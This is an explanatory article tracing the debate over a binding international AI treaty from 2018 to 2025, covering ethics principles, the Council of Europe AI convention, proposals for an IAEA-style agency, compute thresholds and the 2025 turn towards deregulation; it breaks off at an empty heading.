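# How the debate over a binding international AI treaty shifted from 2018 to 2025, and what followed

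## 2018 to 2021: ethical principles instead of treaties

An international AI treaty would legally bind states to rules on developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and researchers have argued since 2018 over whether to conclude one. For the first few years, most of them settled for voluntary ethical principles. Calls for binding rules and an international inspection agency grew in 2023. Several governments turned towards deregulation and national competition in 2025, but by December 2026 calls for binding limits had returned.

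Four organisations produced the main texts from 2018 to 2021. The OECD is a group of mostly rich economies, and UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The Council of Europe, which had 47 member states at the time, is a human-rights organisation that drafts treaties. The European Union is a separate, smaller body whose laws apply directly in its member states.

### What makes an agreement binding

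"Treaty" and "convention" mean the same thing in law. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), which draws on the UN's treaty guide, lists four conditions for a treaty. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. A summit communiqué usually does not meet the first condition.

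When a treaty requires ratification, a state's signature shows only that it is willing to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. After signing, the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it consents to the treaty's duties only when it ratifies. South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) defines entry into force as the moment when a treaty becomes legally binding, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. This can take years. The Council of Europe updated its data-protection convention in 2018, and the update was still not in force at the end of 2020. It needed ratification by every party to the original convention, or by 38 of them by October 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020).

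Some agreements in force bind their parties much more tightly than others. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes the difference on three scales. Precision is how exactly the rules state what the parties must do. Obligation is whether the rules are legal duties. Delegation is how much authority the parties give an outside body to interpret and enforce the rules. A consultative forum rates low on delegation, a body that gathers information and monitors the parties rates in the middle, and a court rates high. Hard law consists of legal duties that are precise, or that a court or regulator can make precise, and that a third party oversees. Soft law is weaker on at least one scale. The scales are independent, so a treaty can be fully binding but too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

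### The 2018 argument

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. It would first bring governments together to discuss AI policy before each wrote its own, since diverging policies are hard to withdraw later. Using Abbott and Snidal's definitions of hard and soft law, they weighed six trade-offs between harder and softer arrangements, such as binding commitment against flexibility, and concluded that the organisation should be weak, at least at first. It would begin as an informal body of governments, advised by industry and academic experts, and would issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards.

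This is a little surprising, because much of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's analysis favours hard law. Binding commitments are most useful where violations are hard to detect, as they would be with AI, because few governments have the expertise to keep up with the technology. States would also have strong reasons to cheat, because AI changes their competitive positions. Erdélyi and Goldsmith concluded that collective oversight and enforcement would probably be indispensable in the long run.

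Erdélyi and Goldsmith favoured an informal start because of uncertainty and politics. Nobody could yet describe the range of problems AI would cause, so early rules might be wrong and hard to change. Military AI and some data mining affect national security, where sovereignty costs (the freedom of decision a government gives up) are highest. States tend to guard information about a technology this consequential, so it is hard to persuade them to accept inspections. Powerful states would want different rules, and a treaty would take years to negotiate while unregulated applications spread. An organisation that had not settled its purpose or membership also did not need a large administration. Informal arrangements can become formal later, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gradually became the World Trade Organization. They also cite the Basel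 Committee of bank supervisors, which stayed informal and did well.

The proposal gives no account of when the hardening would happen. If security and competitive advantage ruled out a treaty in 2018, more capable AI could easily make both obstacles larger, and it is not obvious how a forum for discussion would reduce them.

In *Calls for Global Governance of AI Miss the Mark*, Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, rejected the goal of global AI governance as well as the proposed means. New argued that AI is software, a tool for industries such as finance, transport and healthcare that already have regulators. If AI opened a gap in the rules on international finance, states should write new financial rules. Some advocates wanted global regulation to stop China from shaping AI against democratic values, but New argued that China would not agree to it. Countries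 worried about Chinese systems could pass their own laws, which Chinese firms would have to follow to sell there. New also argued that global rules based on the precautionary principle would limit innovation, much as global restrictions on genetically modified crops, had they been adopted decades ago out of speculative fear, would have denied people the crops' benefits.

Events up to 2021 supported Erdélyi and Goldsmith's pessimism about consensus. Every general AI text with global reach in those years was soft law, and no government set up the organisation they proposed. The divergence they wanted to prevent also began in 2021, when the EU drafted its own AI law.

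New's record is more uneven. Europe did not leave AI to sectoral regulators, as New had argued for. The EU proposal covered many sectors at once, and the Council of Europe finished a binding AI convention in 2024. But the EU's approach broadly matches New's advice to legislate at home and make foreign firms comply. The evidence on China is thin. China joined in the G20's AI principles in 2019 and UNESCO's recommendation in 2021, so it would accept global texts that imposed no legal duties, but nobody presented it with a binding general treaty during these years. The claim about innovation is even harder to check. The comparison with genetically modified crops works only if the fears about AI are equally speculative, which is the point in dispute.

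Governments were already discussing binding rules for one kind of AI, autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Those talks predate the general treaty debate and are held separately under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Before their review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that on the last night a "protocol" was weakened to "an instrument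 containing binding and non-binding elements", and that by 3:30 in the morning "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said outside a closed room, but the other activists ABC News quotes also blame Russia and the United States. The talks are in their fourteenth year and have produced no binding rules and no mandate to negotiate any.

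### Eighty-four sets of principles

Outside the weapons talks, many kinds of organisations wrote ethics guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016, to see whether a global agreement was emerging. Two reviewers independently coded the texts and found 11 principles. None appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 of 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The others were beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and, in only six documents, solidarity.

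The documents agreed less than those counts suggest. Jobin and colleagues found that they differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, which issues and actors it applied to, and how to put it into practice. For transparency, some guidelines called for publishing source code, while others called for disclosing how a system used data, or its limitations. Data-protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. The guidelines variously named developers, designers, institutions and whole industries as responsible, and they disagreed over whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Some aims were also in tension, since larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias but are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

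The coding probably overstates the convergence too. A text counted towards non-maleficence if it raised security, safety, harm, protection or prevention, among other terms, so a company worried about hackers and a charity worried about discrimination could both be counted under that principle. The "global" sample was uneven. The United States and the United Kingdom supplied 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country was represented except through international organisations. The search also favoured texts in English.

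### The OECD and UNESCO texts on the three scales

The OECD's Recommendation on AI of May 2019 was the first set of AI principles that governments adopted together on this scale. In June the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles that drew on it. The Recommendation scores low on obligation because it carries political weight but is not legally binding. It also scores low on precision. For example, it says developers should provide information appropriate to the context, but developers usually judge the context themselves. It scores slightly above zero on delegation because an OECD committee monitors how governments apply it, though no outside body can rule that a government has broken it.

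UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It has more governments behind it than the OECD text and is much longer, with separate chapters on policy areas such as health, education and the environment. It is also more precise in places. For example, it rules out the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, an early example of what campaigners later called a red line. But like the OECD text, it isn't legally binding, so a state that uses AI for these purposes breaks no legal duty under it. Delegation is also at about the same level, since member states report to UNESCO on their progress.

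The United States took part selectively. It backed the OECD principles but stayed out of the Global Partnership on AI, an expert forum that Canada and France had promoted, until 2020. The Trump administration had feared that a focus on regulation would hold back American innovation. When the country joined, officials presented the partnership as a counterweight to China. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it had no vote on the 2021 recommendation. In these years it was willing to accept shared principles and a forum for experts, but it showed no interest in an international regulator, even of the mild kind that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had proposed.

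### Why principles came to look insufficient

Critics complained that companies promoted ethics to avoid law. Jobin and colleagues mention this charge but don't test it. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a 2020 follow-up for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 116 documents and argued more firmly that conflicts of interest put private self-regulation at particular risk of being used to bypass mandatory rules. Their argument rests on incentives, and neither study shows a company avoiding a particular law this way. In the 2019 counts, companies and their alliances issued 23 of the 84 documents, while governments and intergovernmental bodies issued 26, so if principles were a substitute for law, governments chose them at least as often as companies did.

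A second complaint is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. If guidelines agree on "transparency" but disagree on what a developer must disclose, a court or regulator has nothing to apply. But Ienca and Vayena warned that the same disagreements would resurface as soon as anyone tried to write mandatory rules.

The Council of Europe's governments began to consider a legal framework for AI before anyone could have judged the OECD principles. They set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) on 11 September 2019, less than four months after the OECD adopted its text, and asked it to examine whether such a framework was feasible. They more likely turned to law because the Council of Europe usually works through treaties than because principles had failed. Its treaties on data protection and cybercrime already had 55 and 64 parties, and its parliamentary assembly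 had adopted a recommendation on AI and human rights in 2017. In October 2020 the assembly asked for a legally binding instrument, possibly a convention.

The Council of Europe's AI committee finished its feasibility study on 17 December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). The committee found no legal vacuum, since human-rights law applies whatever the technology, but it did find gaps. No existing instrument expressly guaranteed sufficient human control over AI systems, their technical robustness, or explanations of decisions that involved no personal data. Ethics guidelines could not fill those gaps because, in the committee's words, their implementation "entirely relies on the goodwill of those involved".

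The committee then compared several legal forms. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would affirm principles most strongly, but it was unsuited to detailed requirements, and the human-rights court already had too many cases. Updating the data-protection convention would involve existing regulators, but mainly for harms that involve personal data. A new, detailed convention would give states and companies legal certainty and protect individuals directly, but states might refuse to join, or rigid rules might hold back useful research. A framework convention was the compromise. It is as binding as any other treaty, but it sets broad duties and leaves each state wide discretion over how to meet them, with room for more exact protocols later. However, people cannot invoke its rights until their own state has legislated. On the three scales, it is high in obligation and low in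 precision, and its delegation depends on whatever monitoring body the parties agree to create.

In the study, the committee thought the right framework would "likely" combine binding and non-binding instruments, and it asked the governments for instructions to work on elements that "could include a binding legal instrument". This is weaker than the recommendation for a treaty that people often describe. The committee also acknowledged that a state that has voted for a convention, or even signed it, has no duty to ratify it and cannot be forced to do so quickly. Without support from states outside Europe, it added, a convention might make the world's rules more fragmented.

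The European Union could regulate AI without waiting for countries to ratify a treaty. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a regulation that would ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities, and place detailed duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the EU. The draft scored high on all three scales, with national regulators and courts to enforce it and fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But it was still a proposal, and it covered only the EU's own market. It placed no duties on other governments and excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes.

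## 2022 to 2024: calls for an AI agency, and the first AI treaty

In early 2022 the Council of Europe set up a committee to negotiate a binding AI convention, following its feasibility study of 2020. That November OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT. It released a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March, and prominent researchers and company heads began to warn that AI could threaten humanity. The treaty process had started before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot didn't prompt it, and most of the people who raised the alarm in 2023 didn't ask for a treaty.

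### What the 2023 appeals asked for

The best-known early appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm, and tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

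The letter did not mention a treaty, which left open what would happen if one country stopped and another carried on. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that only a few developers could train such models and that six months was too short for others to catch up. That is a reasonable answer for a six-month pause, but a longer one would need some agreement between states.

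On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposed no policy, which probably helped it attract people who disagreed about policy. Bengio, who had called in March for a pause, could sign it alongside OpenAI's leaders, who had argued a week before the statement that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult.

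In a press briefing on 12 June 2023, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would look favourably on an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He liked the IAEA's expertise and its regulatory powers, which he called limited, and stressed that only member states could create such a body. He thought international law suited a ban on autonomous weapons, but that soft law would work better in faster-moving areas, where any norms states set today would probably be outdated tomorrow.

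A month later Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models that do very different jobs. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research. His support for an "IAEA for AI" was therefore looser than that phrase suggests. He also asked for only one treaty, a ban on certain autonomous weapons, with negotiations to finish by 2026.

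### OpenAI's proposed agency

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a more specific proposal in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023). They wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across most fields.

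Projects above a certain threshold would have to admit inspectors, undergo audits and pass tests of compliance with safety standards, while those below it would need no licence or audit. The threshold could be a level of capability or an amount of resources such as compute, the computation used to train a model. For projects above it, the agency could also restrict how widely developers deployed their systems and dictate how securely they kept them. It would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. OpenAI suggested that companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and that individual countries could follow before any international body existed.

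The threshold was convenient for OpenAI because the agency would not have covered the products it was selling, whose risks its leaders considered similar to those of other internet technologies. The argument could still be right, since an agency that inspected every chatbot would have little time for the most dangerous projects. The post also went further than a purely self-interested company might have. It suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year, with an agency to back the limit.

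In October 2023 the United States adopted a compute threshold of its own. The Federal Register (2023) carries the text of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies. They would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department chose a better definition, a model counted if it met two conditions:

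- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- The training ran on a cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

At that maximum speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the run would take weeks. If a foreign company rented such a cluster for the run, the cloud provider would have to report the customer's identity and the training run to the Commerce Department. The rule would not require the company to admit inspectors, pass a test or limit deployment. The order separately required American developers to report on their training and safety tests above the same 10^26 threshold, but they did not need a licence either. The order therefore put OpenAI's trigger into practice and required some disclosure,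 but it left out the powers that would have made the agency resemble a regulator. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

A developer might also avoid a threshold by using a smaller cluster. A cluster with half the capacity could train the same model in about 23 days at its maximum speed, and the model would fall outside the cloud rule's definition. Thresholds also become less effective over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem, but nobody can measure what a model can do before training it, which is when a limit would be most useful.

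OpenAI's post does not mention a treaty either, though the agency it proposes would almost certainly need one. States don't have to let foreign inspectors in unless they agree to, and the IAEA's founding statute is a treaty.

### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, explain that the IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civil sites such as power plants and research reactors. The inspections check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to military programmes. The agency OpenAI described would have more power than the IAEA, which can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot decide who may use a reactor's electricity. That is roughly what limiting deployment would mean for AI.

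The nuclear powers keep their arsenals outside the IAEA's routine inspections. But an AI agency would be of little use unless it inspected the United States and China, which have the leading developers and are the two states best able to refuse inspection.

Afina and Lewis focus on a technical objection. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as highly enriched uranium, which leave measurable traces that inspectors can detect. AI is mostly software with many uses, and open-source models make it even harder to contain. Guterres similarly warned the Security Council that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace". Nuclear inspectors can also check for missing uranium by comparing what a plant should have with what is there, but a check like this wouldn't detect the copying of a model, because the original stays in place.

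The strongest reply comes from Miles Brundage, whom OpenAI's post thanks for his help. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he argues that inspectors could monitor chip supply chains more easily than nuclear ones, because the world has only one TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and one ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. He wants inspectors to know where the biggest data centres are, audit the systems trained in them and check that chips don't go missing. He thinks they could probably follow the ten largest data centres, each worth billions of dollars, but would find the top hundred much harder. They might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. A dangerous change could take hours or even minutes, whereas the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon.

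These arguments are largely compatible. Hardware is a bottleneck while a developer trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and Afina and Lewis accept that training can require supercomputers and heavy investment. After training, the model is a file, and control over it depends on whether the developer kept it secure. An agency could therefore plausibly supervise a few very large training runs, but it could do little about a model already released to the public.

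Guterres told the Security Council that the leading role of private companies in AI had few parallels in other strategic technologies. A treaty binds states, so each government would have to force its own companies to open their data centres and commercial secrets to foreign inspectors.

Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argued in June 2023 that if the alarmists were right about AI and tried to fix it with an IAEA-style solution, "then we're already doomed". On this view, the IAEA has failed at its own job, so it makes no sense to copy it for a greater danger. Afina and Lewis don't want an IAEA for AI either, but they call the agency's inspections extraordinarily successful, with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s. The agency caught several states breaking the rules and, except in North Korea, helped significantly to reverse the violations.

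Watson judges the IAEA too harshly. But the argument applies only if AI is as dangerous as the alarmists believe, and in that case a good record may not be enough. The world survived North Korea's bomb, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, an agency with one comparable failure would not have done its job. People who accept the extinction warning therefore need a stricter agency than the IAEA, and states would be even less willing to create one.

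Brundage found a different limit in Iran, whose nuclear programme was bombed even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings about it. Inspectors can establish what a state is doing, but other states still have to decide how to respond.

Afina and Lewis also questioned the need for such an agency. States founded the IAEA because they feared nuclear war, a fear based on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but in mid-2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. They preferred staged product launches with audits, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, and an international body more like the IPCC. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, also doubted that nuclear governance was a good model.

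### Governments choose softer options

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) credits the declaration with acknowledging the high risks of AI, particularly from systems that do not act as people intend, but says it did not aim for enforceable rules. The declaration scores low on precision, obligation and delegation. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety protocols, again voluntarily.

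The declaration on dangerous AI is still notable because both China and the United States signed it. But they probably signed because it required so little of them, so their signatures are poor evidence that either would have accepted inspectors.

Guterres had meanwhile asked a panel of experts to study the options. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* lists 39 members from 33 countries, who began work in October 2023 and served in a personal capacity. The panel did not recommend an agency but wanted the UN to keep studying the possibility. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy and a panel member, told reporters that the world didn't need one for now, but that the panel was "not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

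The UN panel's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) proposed lighter institutions: a scientific panel that would report each year on AI's capabilities and risks, a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Governments would share information about serious AI incidents voluntarily, and none of these institutions could inspect a laboratory or stop a training run.

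The panel was also concerned that many countries were left out of AI governance, which was a different problem from OpenAI's. It looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Most of the 118 were in the global South. A forum open to every country would help include them, which an agency policing a few American and Chinese companies would not do, at least directly.

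By late 2024, the alarm had led to declarations, voluntary promises and a national reporting rule, but governments had not created an international agency or begun negotiations to create one.

### A treaty that began before ChatGPT

Work on the Council of Europe's convention began before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have been the origin of the treaty. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study that relies heavily on interviews, the negotiating committee started its mandate in January 2022 and first met in April. In June, five months before ChatGPT's release, the member governments told the committee to lead negotiations on a binding agreement.

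It could still have influenced the talks, which did not begin in earnest until spring 2023, just as public alarm was growing. But Hoxtell attributes the timing to the European Commission, which was negotiating for the EU's member states and did not want a treaty that conflicted with the AI Act, the EU's own unfinished AI law. The Commission deliberately slowed the talks until it had a formal mandate in November 2022. American officials took part because they wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly to help in the competition with China. Neither motive has much to do with extinction, and the final text does not include a compute threshold, inspectors or limits on frontier models.

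The committee finished the text in March 2024, and the Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May. It is a framework convention, so its duties are broad, and it applies existing human rights to AI rather than creating new ones. Parties must make sure that AI respects human dignity, equality and privacy, and that it is transparent, accountable and reliable. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions. People must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Parties must assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and decide whether any uses warrant a ban or a moratorium.

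### The two main disputes

The negotiators argued most about private companies. The EU wanted the convention to cover them by default, while letting states opt out. The United States insisted from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and for companies acting on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and an executive order could do little to regulate private firms. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position. Civil-society groups objected that most of the risks came from the private sector, but governments had kept them out of the drafting group.

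The American side largely won. Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies, and must declare its choice. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that every party must still address the risks that companies create, in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Hoxtell sometimes writes as if the treaty excludes companies, which goes a little too far. Norway chose to apply the full duties to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", which could range from a strict law to a voluntary code.

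On national security, the sides were reversed. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, because countries such as China would then have to accept limits on security uses of AI before they could join. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way. The convention exempts national security activities, though it says they should respect international law and democratic institutions.

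The United States and the EU both helped weaken the treaty, the United States by pressing for the flexibility on companies and the EU by pressing for the exemption on security. Both also preferred a text that many states could sign to a stricter one that few would. Companies such as Microsoft and Meta took part but had little need to lobby, since they realised early on that the treaty would put no new direct duties on them. Campaigners won some changes, including the requirement for impact assessments.

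The convention scores high on obligation, at least for public authorities, and low on precision and delegation, much as one would expect of a framework convention. A conference of the parties will exchange information, discuss questions of interpretation and possibly adopt amendments, but it will not be a court, and the parties will write its rules themselves after the treaty takes effect. Csernatoni likewise criticises the lack of strong reporting and enforcement. OpenAI's proposed agency would have been almost the opposite, an outside body with wide powers over a few developers.

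### Signatures without entry into force

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and seven smaller states signed that day, including Norway, Israel and Georgia. Signing was a real change for the United States, which had shown no interest in binding international rules on AI in 2021. But it has not ratified the convention, and Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to do so under Trump. China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

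The convention could not have been in force in early December 2026, although some websites say it entered into force in November 2025. Its final clauses require five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a wait of at least three months after the fifth. Official records show that it had no ratifications in November 2025. The Council of Europe (2026) dates the EU's ratification to 15 May 2026, and the Dutch table still showed no other in late October.

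Signatures have come in more steadily. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU counts as a single party and is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the three required member-state ratifications will have to come from Council members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and ratification by any three would meet the condition.

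## 2025: governments turn to deregulation and competition

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The same order cancelled dozens of Biden's measures on other subjects. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting rules on very large training runs in Biden's AI order.

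Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It required officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The order does not mention treaties, but the administration made its view of international rules clear in Paris less than three weeks later.

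### The Paris summit

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February. It was the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, but Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that the series had become much less focused on safety.

The summit's declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists six priorities: making AI widely accessible, making it trustworthy, encouraging innovation without concentrating AI in a few companies, benefiting workers, protecting the environment, and coordinating policy between governments. The signatories also welcomed a planned observatory on AI's energy use and a new platform for public-interest AI. They gave safety one short paragraph, in which they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised more work on transparency and "information integrity". The declaration does not mention the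 risk of people losing control of AI, which was a large part of the reason for the Bletchley summit.

The declaration is not binding and mostly records what the participants had discussed or recognised, so it scores very low on precision and obligation. It gives no outside body any authority, although the signatories repeated their support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, as did the EU and the African Union Commission, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

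US Vice President JD Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also thought it would protect the largest companies, and said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. He complained about two EU laws as examples: the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and the GDPR, a privacy law whose costs lead some small firms to block European users. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies.

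Vance called for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI and not strangle it, and he promised to work with allies to keep American chips and AI away from hostile states. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took this as a reference to China.

The United States government declined to give its reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette, so the speech is the best available guide to them. It seems unlikely that the United States objected to non-binding declarations in general, because it endorsed one at the next summit, in New Delhi, in February 2026. China also endorsed that declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's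 science and technology adviser, still repeated the American rejection of global governance at that summit, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Paris text's language on inequality, sustainability and the UN's role may have been the larger obstacle.

Britain's stated reasons for refusing suggest that it found the text too weak, which was almost the opposite of Vance's objection. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought the text avoided harder questions about national security. Twycross added that the government still intended to legislate on AI.

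Not everyone believed this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help British firms work with American partners. Downing Street denied that it had followed the United States. There is no direct evidence that it did, but Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium at the time, so Britain had good reason to avoid a quarrel. The official reason is also a little odd, because Britain had signed the vague Bletchley Declaration and didn't name a passage in the Paris text that it wanted to change.

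Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe's binding AI convention on 11 February, the day Vance spoke. Both also signed the Paris declaration, so governments in general did not give up on binding rules at the summit there.

### Europe, Britain and OpenAI change course

On the same day, the European Commission adopted its work programme for the year, which listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it was dropping the directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

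The EU's AI Act continued to take effect, with its bans applying from 2 February 2025 and its duties for makers of general-purpose models from 2 August. In early July, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the main remaining obligations. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed postponing most of the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and giving AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The package would mainly have delayed the law's requirements, though it would also have loosened some of them.

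Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including the use of AI to make chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute's emphasis changed, but it still worked on dangerous AI. As before, it tested advanced models but had no power to regulate them.

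OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his position more clearly. On 16 May 2023, at a Senate subcommittee hearing titled *Oversight of A.I.*, he said the United States should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. He mentioned the IAEA as a precedent for international rules. On 8 May 2025, he testified at a hearing titled *Winning the AI Race*. When Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired it, asked what would happen to the race with China if the United States adopted a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

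The contrast is partly due to the different questions. In 2023 Altman had proposed licences only for the most capable models, while Cruz asked about approval for AI in general. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and in 2025 Altman did not defend even a narrow version. He told the senators that some policy was good but that he had become more afraid of it going too far. The 2023 testimony may also have made OpenAI seem more open to regulation than it was. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

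### Two plans in July

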